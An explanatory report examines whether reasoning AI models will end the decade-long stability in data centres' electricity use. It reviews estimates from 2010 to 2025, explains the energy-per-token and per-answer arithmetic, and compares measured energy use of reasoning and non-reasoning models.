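# Will reasoning AI models end the long stability of computing's energy use?

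## What is the claim, and what would show that it is right?

A data centre is a building that houses servers, the computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere, along with their cooling and power equipment. Data centres handle web searches, bank records, video streams and AI chatbots. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), put their electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh). A terawatt-hour is a trillion watt-hours (Wh), and one watt-hour keeps a ten-watt bulb lit for six minutes.

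Between 2010 and 2018, data centres' electricity use rose by about 6% while the computation they performed grew by 550%, according to earlier research cited in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025). Whether this stability in energy use will last is now in dispute.

Their paper, from November 2025, is a short argument with no measurements of its own. Philipp Wiesner and Odej Kao in Berlin, Daniel O'Neill in Barcelona and Francesca Larosa in Stockholm credit the stabilisation to two things. Chips, buildings and software kept getting more efficient, and each wave of new demand, from search to cloud computing to video streaming, slowed once people had about as much of the service as they wanted, a point known as saturation.

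They argue that both supports are now giving way. Hardware efficiency is nearing physical limits, whatever the hardware is used for. Reasoning models affect demand. They do better the longer they compute, so developers always have a use for more computing and can put any efficiency gain into it. Even if chips became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times more efficient, they expect the gains to go mostly into deeper reasoning and wider deployment. They conclude that efficiency alone will not make reasoning AI sustainable, and they propose caps on data centres' energy, taxes on resource use, and training methods that reward a model for efficiency as well as accuracy.

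### Training, inference and reasoning

AI models need computing at two stages, training and inference. Training builds the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the first phase of training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that do many calculations in parallel) for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model each time someone uses it. Developers pay for most of the training once per model, and for inference with every request.

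A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. It makes one pass through its network for each token it writes, so on the same model an answer ten times as long needs very roughly ten times the computing. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading computing as a commodity, describes how AI companies also meter and price their services by the token.

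Earlier chatbots began writing the answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", which can be much longer than the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that ends up ground and then drowned. The model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and explains why at some length. The reasoning model goes through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and answers "a coffee bean".

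The first widely used model of this kind was OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) showed that o1's accuracy rose with more computing during training and with more computing spent on each question, which is called test-time compute. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's previous model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%. It reached 83% when the testers took a consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts and picked the best.

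Raising accuracy from 74% to 93% took something like a thousand times the computing. This pattern is behind the claim that demand has no natural stopping point, since multiplying the computing again nearly always gives a slightly better answer. Agents also add to the work because they carry out multi-step tasks by calling a model repeatedly and using tools such as a web browser. A single request from a person can therefore set off many rounds of inference.

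### Energy as service times intensity

The whole dispute runs through one piece of arithmetic:

energy = computing service × energy intensity

Computing's energy use is the amount of computing done (computing service) multiplied by the electricity each unit of it takes (energy intensity). Bashir, Irwin and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Computing*, write this as E = d/e, where d is demand in processor cycles and e is efficiency in cycles per kilowatt-hour. Because the equation is true by definition, it cannot explain why energy use rose, but it shows that demand must have risen, efficiency must have fallen, or both.

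What matters is how fast each term changes. If demand grows faster than efficiency, Bashir and colleagues point out, energy use grows exponentially, and if it grows more slowly, energy use shrinks. Energy stays flat only when service and intensity change at equal and opposite rates. (In everyday percentages the two numbers look unequal, because a doubling of service, +100%, needs a halving of intensity, −50%.)

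If service grows by 25% a year and intensity falls by 20%, energy use stays flat, since 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. These rates are close to those implied by the 2010–2018 figures. If service instead grows by 45% a year while intensity still falls by 20%, energy use rises by 16% a year and doubles in under five years. Energy use also rises by about 16% a year if service keeps growing at 25% but intensity falls by only 7%. The electricity total alone therefore can't show whether demand growth has sped up or efficiency gains have slowed. Wiesner and colleagues expect both faster demand growth and slower efficiency gains.

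The equation also shows a gap in the argument about reinvested gains. If efficiency improves ten-thousandfold and developers put all of the improvement into more computing, energy use stays where it was, as it did during the long period of stability. For energy use to rise, service has to grow by more than efficiency does, which means somebody has to spend more on electricity. The reinvestment argument therefore supports the claim that efficiency will not cut energy use, but it does not by itself support the claim that energy use will climb.

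A further difficulty is deciding what to count as service. For AI the right-hand side can be split further:

energy = answers × tokens per answer × energy per token × PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead for things like cooling. If new chips halve the energy per token while reasoning makes answers ten times longer, energy per answer goes up fivefold. Efficiency has then doubled if measured per token but fallen to a fifth if measured per answer, and both measurements are correct. The same ambiguity explains why two findings in the IEA's 2026 analysis look contradictory at first. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, but video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy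 than a simple text query.

### Three tests of a break

"Breaking the stabilisation" can mean at least three things, and they do not come out the same way.

1. **Total:** data centres' yearly electricity use stops being flat.
2. **Share:** data centres take a growing part of the world's electricity.
3. **Coupling:** electricity use grows as fast as computing itself, because energy intensity has stopped falling.

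The total test needs some tolerance, since the stabilisation was never perfectly flat. Bashir and colleagues stress that energy use still rose by well under 1% a year between 2010 and 2018, which means demand was already growing slightly faster than efficiency. The IEA found growth of 17% in 2025, which is beyond any reasonable tolerance, so on this test the stabilisation is over.

The share test compares data centres with everything else that uses power, which is what matters to people planning grids. If world electricity demand and data centres' use both grow by 3% a year, data centres' use is not flat, but their share stays the same. In 2025 their use grew much faster than that. World demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's April 2026 news release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and data centres' share rose by about 14% in relative terms. The share was around 1.5% in 2024,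 and the agency projects about 3% in 2030, when data centres would use 950 TWh. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* reported a similar outlook in November 2026. A rising share is not always a bad sign, because computing replaces other activities. Bashir and colleagues give the example of video calls in place of business trips, and some of the extra electricity may replace fuel burned elsewhere.

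Coupling is the most demanding of the three and the closest to what Wiesner and colleagues fear. They forecast that energy use will begin to follow computing demand more directly as hardware and buildings near their limits. The forecast is one of degree. During the stabilisation, each doubling of computing came with about 2% more electricity, whereas under full coupling it would come with 100% more.

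Nobody can say precisely where AI falls between those two numbers because, as the IEA acknowledges, no comprehensive statistics exist on how much people use AI. Rough measures still indicate that AI's electricity use is growing fast, but a good deal more slowly than its computing. Major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times the revenue over the past year, while electricity use rose by 50% in AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of accelerators for training and running AI models. Each doubling of users therefore came with about 29% more electricity, and each doubling of revenue with about 19%. Both figures are loose, since these data centres also train models and serve other customers. If each user's requests also came to need more computing, as the spread of reasoning suggests, then computing grew by more than the number of users, and electricity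 use was less closely tied to it than the 29% figure implies.

None of the tests is about carbon emissions, although the title of the 2025 paper refers to sustainability. Emissions also depend on how clean the electricity is. Using the 6% estimate for energy and figures for the American grid, Bashir and colleagues calculated that computing's carbon footprint shrank by about 1.6% a year between 2010 and 2017, even though its energy use rose slightly.

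### Did reasoning models cause it?

Even if computing's energy use is no longer stable, reasoning models may not be the cause. The IEA's earlier report *Energy and AI*, from April 2025, put data centres' electricity consumption at 415 TWh in 2024 and its growth at about 12% a year since 2017. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, some seven years into that growth, so reasoning models can at most have steepened a rise that began without them.

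Whether reasoning models have steepened the rise in computing's energy use depends partly on how much electricity they use. Data centres used about 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. To attribute a large part of that increase to reasoning models, one would need to know how many answers they produce, how much electricity each answer takes, and how much goes into training them. The growth of AI-focused data centres is not enough evidence, because they also generate images and video and answer simple questions. The IEA says three trends shape AI's electricity demand: better efficiency, a surge in use, and new capabilities that allow more energy-intensive tasks. Reasoning belongs mainly to the third, which also includes video.

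It is harder to tell how much electricity computing would have used without reasoning models. The IEA describes shortages of chips, memory and grid connections. If these shortages limit how many accelerators companies can run, those accelerators would probably have been busy anyway, with reasoning changing what they computed more than how much electricity they used. The effect could be larger over several years, because customers who pay for reasoning give companies a reason to build more data centres and investors a reason to fund them.

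One version of the claim survives the timing objection, and it is the one Wiesner and colleagues rely on most. Earlier waves of computing also pushed up demand, and each eventually slowed. They predict that this one will not, so even if something else ended the stabilisation, reasoning models would prevent a new one. The prediction would be wrong if tokens kept getting cheaper but users stopped asking for longer reasoning, and electricity use in AI-focused data centres levelled off without a shortage of chips or power to explain it. That would show that reasoning had reached saturation, as search and streaming did before it.

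## Was computing's electricity use ever stable, and when did that end?

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) produced the figures behind the stabilisation, about 6% more electricity for 550% more computing, in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*. They wanted to correct a common belief that when demand for data centres' services rises quickly, their electricity use must rise just as quickly. Several widely quoted analysts had said that this electricity use had doubled over the previous decade and would triple or quadruple over the next.

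Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) reviewed more than 100 publications for *Data Centre Energy Use*. They point out that most governments collect no separate statistics on data centres and count their electricity under commercial buildings. Almost all the figures in this history therefore come from models, with some national statistics and company reports to check them against.

### Counting the servers

Masanet and colleagues built their estimate from the bottom up. They used shipments and typical lifetimes of servers, storage drives and network equipment to work out how many of each device were running each year. They multiplied those numbers by the electricity each kind of device draws, added up the results, and multiplied the sum by a PUE suited to the type of data centre and the region. For example, a million servers averaging 300 watts use 2.6 TWh in a year, and a PUE of 1.5 brings the total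 to 3.9 TWh.

The model gave 194 TWh for 2010 and 205 TWh for 2018, about 1% of the world's electricity. To measure computing output, the researchers used compute instances. An instance is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can run many of them. By 2018 the number of instances was 6.5 times its 2010 level, writes one of the five researchers, Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. The fall in energy intensity follows from these numbers:

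energy per instance, 2018 relative to 2010 = (205 ÷ 194) ÷ 6.5 = 0.163

An instance in 2018 therefore used about 84% less electricity than one in 2010, an average compound fall of about 20% a year. Over the same years the number of instances grew by 26% a year, so total electricity use rose by only about 0.7% a year.

The 20% fall depends on using instances as the unit. It would be steeper if measured against data traffic, which rose 11-fold, or storage capacity, which rose 26-fold. An instance also isn't a fixed amount of computing, since some virtual machines do far more work than others. The electricity total is calculated from shipments, lifetimes and wattages instead, so the finding that use stayed flat is more reliable than the exact rate at which efficiency improved.

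The same team estimated that data centres used 153 TWh of electricity in 2005, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Data centres' electricity use therefore grew by nearly 5% a year between 2005 and 2010. On these numbers, the stabilisation was an eight-year pause in a longer rise rather than computing's normal condition.

### What held electricity use down

Koomey lists the improvements the team found between 2010 and 2018:

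- Electricity per unit of computing on a typical server fell to a quarter.
- The number of servers needed per workload fell to a fifth.
- PUE fell by 25%.
- Electricity per terabyte of storage fell almost to a tenth.

It is tempting to multiply the first three together, but that would make an instance about 27 times more efficient, when the actual gain was about sixfold. The first two overlap. To see how, split energy per instance into parts that do multiply:

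energy per instance = servers per instance × electricity per server × PUE

Servers per instance fell to 0.20 of their 2010 level and PUE to 0.75 of its 2010 level, which together would have cut electricity per instance to 0.15 of the 2010 level. It actually fell to 0.163, so the electricity each server used, including its share of storage and network equipment, must have risen by about 8%. A typical server in 2018 therefore drew about as much power as one in 2010 but did roughly four times the computing. This explains much of how it could carry five times as many workloads, so the fourfold and fivefold gains are largely the same gain measured in two ways.

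The rest of the fivefold gain came from filling servers that had been mostly idle. An idle server still draws a good deal of power. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that a conventional server today idles at about 30% of its maximum power. On that assumption, five servers each working at 10% of capacity draw 37% of their maximum, or 1.85 times the maximum of a single machine. One server doing all that work would run at half capacity and draw 65% of its maximum, using about a third as much electricity. Virtual machines made this consolidation possible by letting several customers' software share one server without interfering.

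The move to large cloud sites spread the practice. In 2010 most organisations kept servers in their own buildings. Fewer than 10% of deployments were at hyperscale operators (the giant sites of companies like Google, Amazon and Microsoft) or in colocation centres, where companies rent space in a shared building. By 2023 those two groups held 74% of servers, according to *Data center energy and AI in 2025* (Mytton, 2025), a summary of American data. Large sites also waste less power on cooling. Google's own sites have PUEs between 1.08 and 1.19, against an industry average of 1.58 in 2023. Moving a server from a building with a PUE of 2.0 to one with 1.1 cuts its total electricity use by 45%, even if the server itself stays the same.

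More efficient buildings mattered more than the 25% fall in PUE suggests. Dividing the 2010 and 2018 totals by PUE shows that the computing equipment itself used about 41% more electricity in 2018, a rise of some 4% a year, close to the growth rate of the late 2000s. The fall in PUE offset nearly all of that increase.

Several of these savings can't happen twice. PUE can't go below 1.0, and an organisation can close its half-empty server room only once. When three quarters of servers are already at large sites, at most a quarter are left to move. Filling idle machines also has a ceiling, since operators keep some capacity free for busy hours. Better chips and denser drives can bring another gain with each new generation, though how long that can go on is a separate question. Even a big repeatable gain may not be enough to hold electricity use steady. Electricity per terabyte of storage fell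 almost tenfold, but capacity grew 26-fold, so electricity for storage rose to more than two and a half times its 2010 level.

Masanet and colleagues did not expect the flat period to last indefinitely. They estimated that the remaining efficiency gains could let compute instances double once more with a negligible increase in electricity use, provided that governments and companies kept pushing for efficiency. At the past growth rate of 26% a year, instances double in three years, so those gains would have been used up around 2021. Masanet told Data Center Dynamics that action was needed to avoid a possible sharp rise later in the decade.

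### Rival estimates

Ralph Hintemann and Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, a German research group, estimated that data centres worldwide used 310–330 TWh in 2018, excluding cryptocurrency mining. That is 50–60% above the figure for the same year in Masanet and colleagues' *Science* paper. Hintemann and Hinterholzer worked from detailed surveys of German data centres and scaled up to the world. Kamiya and Coroamă rated the Borderstep work medium-high in quality and the *Science* paper high, partly because Borderstep gives little detail on its global assumptions. They say the ratings are their own judgement, because they tried to define fixed criteria and found the studies too different.

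Even if Borderstep's higher figure for 2018 is right, electricity use may still have been stable, since the figure for 2010 may also have been too low. The least favourable case for stability pairs Borderstep's 320 TWh or so for 2018 with the 194 TWh for 2010. Electricity use would then have grown by about 6.5% a year, though electricity per instance would still have fallen by about 16% a year. The dispute therefore casts more doubt on the flat total than on the rapid gain in efficiency.

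A better test is to compare two years within one team's work. Four examples from Kamiya and Coroamă's review give a mixed but mostly reassuring result:

- Jens Malmodin and colleagues, who collected figures from operators, found 220 TWh in 2015 and 223 TWh in 2020.
- Martijn Koot and Fons Wijnhoven of the University of Twente found 286 TWh in 2016 and 240–275 TWh in 2020, a fall.
- The equipment maker Schneider Electric had use rising from 284 to 341 TWh between 2015 and 2020, nearly 4% a year.
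- The IEA, working with an earlier version of the model behind the *Science* paper, put 2014 at 194 TWh, the same as Masanet and colleagues' later figure for 2010.

None of these comes near the doubling that some analysts had described. Over the 2010s, electricity use was flat or grew by a few per cent a year, while the amount of computing grew many times faster.

People believed in the doubling partly because the estimates behind it were hard to check. In *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton and Ashtine (2022) collected 258 estimates from 46 publications and traced the 676 sources behind them. Only 31% of those sources had passed peer review, 11% had broken web links, and another 10% were cited too vaguely to find. Of the publications, 43% relied on data from the market-research firm IDC and 30% on data from the network-equipment maker Cisco, which outsiders can't easily check.

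Their slides on the review show 16 estimates for 2010, ranging from 189 to 273 TWh with a median of about 198. The 21 estimates for 2020 range from 196 to 1,200 TWh, with a median of 299. The 2020 estimates vary much more because many of them were forecasts made years earlier.

The 1,200 TWh was the worst case in a 2015 forecast by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of the Chinese technology company Huawei. They projected data traffic and multiplied it by an assumed amount of electricity per unit of traffic. This method overestimates electricity use when efficiency improves faster than assumed. Traffic rose 11-fold from 2010 to 2018, and if electricity use had grown as fast, data centres would have used more than 2,100 TWh in 2018, about ten times Masanet and colleagues' estimate. Andrae later lowered his estimate for 2020 to 196–299 TWh.

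Mytton and Ashtine declined to say which estimate was best. Three years later, writing alone, Mytton said that only Masanet's group and Borderstep had produced credible global models.

### Networks and devices

All of these estimates cover only data centres. Mytton cites figures of 260–360 TWh for the networks that carried data to users in 2022, and 240–340 TWh for data centres. A network's electricity use depends mainly on how many ports its equipment has, and much less on how much data passes through, so it does not respond to demand in the way that servers' electricity use does.

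Computing also uses electricity outside data centres, in networks and in devices such as phones, laptops and televisions. Published studies for 2015 and 2020 attribute roughly 18–41% of the carbon footprint of information and communication technology to data centres, and the rest to networks and users' devices. Carbon is an imperfect stand-in for electricity, but more than half of the footprint in those years came from outside data centres. The finding of stable electricity use covers only data centres, so it does not by itself show that computing as a whole used a steady amount of power.

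### When the flat period ended

The clearest date for the end of this stability comes from American data. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, models the country's data centres with the same bottom-up method, and Arman Shehabi and Sarah Smith, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, work on these studies. The laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, as Mytton summarises it, estimates that use stayed at around 60 TWh from 2014 to 2016 and began to climb in about 2017. Use reached 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, growing 18% a year. In 2016 the laboratory had projected 73 TWh for 2020, a level the country passed at least two years early.

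Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, estimate that American data centers used more than 200 TWh in 2025, or 4.8% of the country's electricity demand, up from 1.9% in 2018. Smith and colleagues, in the laboratory's latest update, estimate 192 TWh for 2024 and model a 22% rise in 2025, which implies about 234 TWh. Their shipment data cover only the first three quarters of 2025, so part of the 2025 rise is a projection. They also slightly lowered their estimates for earlier years, mainly because newer data showed fewer GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024, and because industry experts told them that servers running AI inference sit idle more than they had assumed.

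The world's turning point seems to have come at about the same time. Counting back from 415 TWh in 2024 at the IEA's 12% annual growth since 2017 gives about 188 TWh in 2017 and 210 TWh in 2018. The 2018 figure is close to the 205 TWh in the *Science* paper, so the two accounts are consistent. Electricity use was already growing in 2018, the last year of the flat period, but comparing only 2010 with 2018 hides that growth.

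The year this stability ended is less certain for the world than for the United States. The IEA's growth rate implies about 264 TWh in 2020, while Malmodin and colleagues found 223 TWh, and their figures show use still flat. Few careful estimates show it still flat by 2023. Kamiya and Coroamă estimated 300–380 TWh for that year using three methods. The best global studies averaged 335 TWh, the best national and regional studies added up to about 360 TWh, and figures from 60 large operators suggested about 340 TWh. Masanet and colleagues had expected about 210 TWh in 2023 if recent trends continued.

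### Why electricity use began to rise

Demand kept growing, and the savings that had offset it weakened. According to IEA analysis reprinted by the energy publication REGlobal, the demand came from cloud computing, online video, social media and AI. Worldwide, the capacity of servers with accelerators grew four times as fast as total server capacity between 2015 and 2024. These servers use much less electricity for a given task, but they also made new tasks possible, and the extra work used more electricity than the efficiency gains saved.

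Server counts reflect the weakening of the older savings. From 2010 to 2018, the world's stock of physical servers grew by only 30%, because operators could put new work on existing machines. Smith and colleagues estimate that the US stock then nearly doubled, from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024. Only 4.2 million of the 2024 servers had accelerators. Although the two figures cover different areas, they suggest that by the late 2010s operators had used up much of their machines' spare capacity and needed more machines to handle new work.

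New servers also drew more power. The average server with two processors drew 365 watts between 2007 and 2023, according to Mytton, while measurements for 2023 and 2024 put it at 600–750 watts. The newer servers also do more work, so the increase isn't all waste, but higher power per server and a growing number of servers both raise electricity use.

The efficiency of data-centre buildings improved more slowly than before. Smith and colleagues put the average American PUE at 1.55 in 2018 and 1.45 in 2024, a fall of about 1% a year, compared with about 3.5% a year worldwide during the stabilisation. Mytton reports that the industry average PUE had been flat for several years by 2023.

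AI accounted for less than half of the growth in American data centres' electricity use between 2018 and 2023. Total use rose by 100 TWh over that period. AI servers used 2 TWh in 2017 and 40 TWh in 2023, so they directly added at most 38 TWh, or about 44 TWh with cooling at the PUE of 1.15 that Smith and colleagues estimate for AI facilities. The rest came from ordinary servers, storage and the buildings around them. Data centres' use would therefore have risen without AI, though more slowly, which counts against the view that AI alone ended the stabilisation.

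Global estimates are consistent with this, though they are rougher. Studies reviewed by Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that AI used 10–50 TWh of electricity in data centres in 2023, or 5–15% of the data-centre total. By then, most estimates already put that total at least 100 TWh above its 2018 level. Definitions differ here too, as some researchers count only GPUs from Nvidia, the largest maker, while others include other companies' accelerators or ordinary processors that run AI models.

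### Electricity use in 2025

By 2025 AI had gone from a minor to a leading cause of growth in data centre electricity use. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reports that the IEA expects use by AI-focused data centres to triple to 465 TWh by 2030, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025. Their use had grown by half in a year, so they added about 52 TWh, three quarters of the total increase. Use by all other data centres grew by about 6%.

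That 6% growth is twice the 2025 growth rate of world electricity demand. Data centres outside the AI boom were also growing faster than they did during the stabilisation, so computing's electricity use would not have become stable again even without AI.

Companies' own reports provide a check that doesn't depend on models of server shipments. Kamiya and Coroamă added up the electricity use of the four largest operators, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and found that it rose from about 35 TWh in 2018 to more than 110 TWh in 2023, or about 26% a year. Data centres used about 80% of the 2023 figure, or 90 TWh, which is a quarter of the world total for data centres. The increase overstates the growth of computing's electricity use as a whole, because some of the work had moved from customers' own server rooms to the cloud, but there is little doubt that total use rose.

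Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* reports that Google's electricity use rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, or about 25% a year, and passed the highest growth path that Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, had modelled in 2023. Google researchers had reported that machine learning used 2–3 TWh in 2021, or 10–15% of the company's energy. This implies a total of about 20 TWh that year and, given the later growth, roughly 45 TWh or more in 2025.

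Axios gives no separate totals for the other three companies, but De Vries-Gao estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together added demand between 2022 and 2025 equal to about twice New York City's yearly electricity use. Google, Microsoft and Amazon reported better energy efficiency in their latest sustainability reports, but their total use grew.

Company totals also include electricity used outside data centres, and the share varies widely between companies. In 2023 data centres made up 98% of Meta's electricity use but 67% of Apple's. Amazon runs warehouses as well as cloud computing.

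### The danger of joining different series

Much confusion about this history comes from comparing one source's figure for an early year with another's for a later one. The IEA estimated 200 TWh for 2018. One of its reports gave 460 TWh for 2022, an apparent rise of 130%, but that figure includes cryptocurrency mining. Without mining, the 2022 total was 350 TWh, a rise of 75%. Another IEA report gave 240–340 TWh for the same year, a rise of 20% to 70%, so the estimated growth from the same 2018 figure varies by a factor of about six.

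Comparing mismatched estimates can also make electricity use appear to fall. The World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union estimated 195 TWh for 2022, slightly less than the *Science* paper's 205 TWh for 2018, but their total leaves out the data centres that companies run for themselves. Even a single organisation's figures may not be comparable. In September 2023 the consulting firm BCG estimated that American data centres had used 126 TWh in 2022, and nine months later it gave 325 TWh for 2024. The figure nearly tripled because the firm had changed its estimate, not because electricity use had grown that much in two years.

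Growth rates are safe only when both ends come from the same series. These are the ones that support the account above:

| Series | What it covers | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masanet and colleagues | World data centres | 194 TWh (2010) | 205 TWh (2018) | 0.7% |
| IEA | World data centres | about 188 TWh (2017, implied) | 415 TWh (2024) | about 12% |
| IEA | World data centres | 415 TWh (2024) | 485 TWh (2025) | 17% |
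| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | US data centres | 76 TWh (2018) | 176 TWh (2023) | 18% |
| Smith and colleagues | US data centres | 192 TWh (2024) | about 234 TWh (2025, part projection) | 22% |
| Kamiya and Coroamă | Four largest operators, whole company | about 35 TWh (2018) | over 110 TWh (2023) | about 26% |

American data centres had more than doubled their electricity use since 2018 by the time o1 appeared. Reasoning models can only have contributed to the most recent growth, when the annual rate rose from an average of 12% to 17% worldwide, and from 14% in 2024 to 22% in 2025 in the United States.

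## How much more electricity does a reasoning model use per answer?

On busy commercial servers, a reasoning model probably uses 10 to 15 times as much electricity per answer as a chatbot that replies immediately, or about 4–5 Wh compared with 0.3 Wh. Individual tests have found ratios from 1.2 to more than 500. The ratio depends mainly on how much longer the reasoning answer is. The watt-hours per answer also depend on how many users share the machine and which equipment the researchers count.

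### From prompt to answer

A language model first reads the prompt, a stage called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are there from the start, so the accelerators can work on them in parallel. In the next stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all the ones before it. Decoding therefore takes most of the energy in most everyday use, as Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) explain in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, and its share is even larger when a model reasons.

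Each time the model writes a token, it has to take every earlier token into account. To avoid repeating calculations, the server keeps its intermediate results for each token in the accelerators' memory, in what is called the key-value cache. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes. For each new token, the accelerators fetch the cache and the model's parameters (the billions of numbers learned in training) and do a fairly small amount of arithmetic. Fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so accelerators serving a single user spend much of their time waiting for data.

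Servers put that waiting time to use by handling many users together, a technique called batching. The accelerators fetch the parameters once and use them to write the next token of many answers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the saving on a server with two Nvidia GPUs running Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model with 27 billion parameters. With one request arriving per second, the server drew 1,185 watts and wrote 401 tokens per second. With 16 requests per second, it drew 1,375 watts and wrote 1,494 tokens per second. Power rose by 16% while output nearly quadrupled, so the energy per token fell from 2.96 joules to 0.92. (A watt-hour is 3,600 joules.)

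A busy server draws nearly constant power, so the energy an answer uses depends on its share of the server's time, which grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

Long answers use somewhat more energy than this because a server can handle fewer of them at once. A server with memory for a cache of one million tokens can serve 1,250 conversations of 800 tokens, but only about 180 of 5,500 tokens. Each fetch of the parameters then yields fewer tokens, and the accelerators have to read a longer cache to produce each one. In Nvidia's benchmarks of three open models, which Oviedo and colleagues reprint, servers produced 27–36% fewer tokens per second when answers grew from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. If power stayed the same, each token took 37–57% more energy.

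### The energy formula

Oviedo and colleagues express this as a formula:

energy per answer (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)

Dividing an answer's tokens by the server's tokens per second gives the seconds of server time the answer uses. Multiplying that time by the server's power in kilowatts gives the answer's energy use in kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts this to watt-hours. Tokens per second measures the server's output for all users combined, so batching raises it.

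Take a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres. Its maximum power is 10.2 kW, and a busy one typically draws about 70% of that, or 7.1 kW. With a PUE of 1.2 and an output of 2,300 tokens per second, an answer of 300 tokens uses:

1.2 × 7.1 × 300 ÷ (3.6 × 2,300) = 0.31 Wh

An answer of 5,000 tokens uses 5.1 Wh. The short answer takes the equivalent of 0.13 seconds of the whole server's time, and the long one takes 2.2 seconds. The two calculations differ only in the answer's length, so the long answer, which is 16.7 times as long, uses 16.7 times as much energy.

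The researchers took throughput figures from benchmarks of five open models and ran the formula with 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median energy use was 0.31 Wh for ordinary queries, which had a median length of 300 tokens, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For long queries, with a median length of 5,000 tokens, the median energy use was 3.91 Wh, and half of the results fell between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh.

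The long queries therefore used 13 times as much energy in the simulation, a smaller multiple than in the worked example because the simulated servers generated more tokens per second when answers were longer. Processing the prompt also takes server time, and a long answer spreads that time over more output tokens.

The true multiple is probably somewhat higher than 13. The benchmarks stop at about 4,000 output tokens, and the simulation assumes constant throughput beyond that, although the researchers acknowledge that real servers slow down. In a version of the simulation where a server's power rises with its throughput, the median was 20% higher for long answers but only 3% higher for short ones.

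### What tests of reasoning models found

If the formula is right, turning reasoning on should lengthen answers but barely change the energy per token. Luo and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3.8-27B the same problems with reasoning on and off. On 90 problems from the AIME maths exam, the model used an average of 10,506 tokens and 87 Wh per problem with reasoning on, compared with 5,991 tokens and 50 Wh with it off. Tokens and energy both rose by about 75%, and energy per token differed by less than 1%. On an easier set of maths problems, reasoning increased both by 21%. The increases were modest because the model wrote long answers even with reasoning off.

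In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in much smaller models. They ran their tests on a single consumer GPU, with 15 prompts that ranged from "What is the capital of France?" to a request to explain how a neural network works. In the five models that could run with reasoning on or off, reasoning raised the energy per prompt by 1.7 to 7 times but the energy per token by only 1–9%.

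Both tests handled one request at a time, unlike a commercial service. The main source of measurements under shared conditions is ML.ENERGY, a benchmark and public leaderboard from the group that University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) describes. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced a third version in February, with reasoning tasks and newer chips. Oviedo and colleagues list some of its results, which cover the GPUs alone:

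- Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta that does not reason, used a median of 0.21 Wh per answer on H100 chips and wrote 367 tokens on average.
- DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used a median of 7.45 Wh on Nvidia's newer B200 chips and wrote 11,287 tokens on average.
- DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's underlying design, used 3.32 Wh on the same newer chips and wrote 8,968 tokens on average.

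R1 generated 31 times as many tokens as Llama and used 35 times as much energy, even though it ran on better chips. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that it would have used 20.9 Wh on H100s, about 100 times as much as Llama. R1's answers were 26% longer than those of V3, another DeepSeek model, but used 2.2 times as much energy, more than their extra length and the crowding effect of long answers seem likely to explain.

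The most quoted comparison comes from the AI Energy Score project, led by Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of the software company Salesforce. In December 2025 they published tests of 40 open models, each answering 1,000 prompts. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported that models used 100 times more power on average when they reasoned, but Fortune (2025), which ran the same story a day later, gave the figure as 30 times.

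AllMind's summary of the story, which also gives the figure of 30 times, includes results for individual models. DeepSeek's R1 used 50 Wh per 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 Wh with it on, about 150 times as much. Microsoft's Phi 4 went from 18 to 9,462 Wh, an increase of more than 500 times. When models differ this much, the average depends heavily on how it is calculated, for instance on whether one averages the models' ratios or their energy use.

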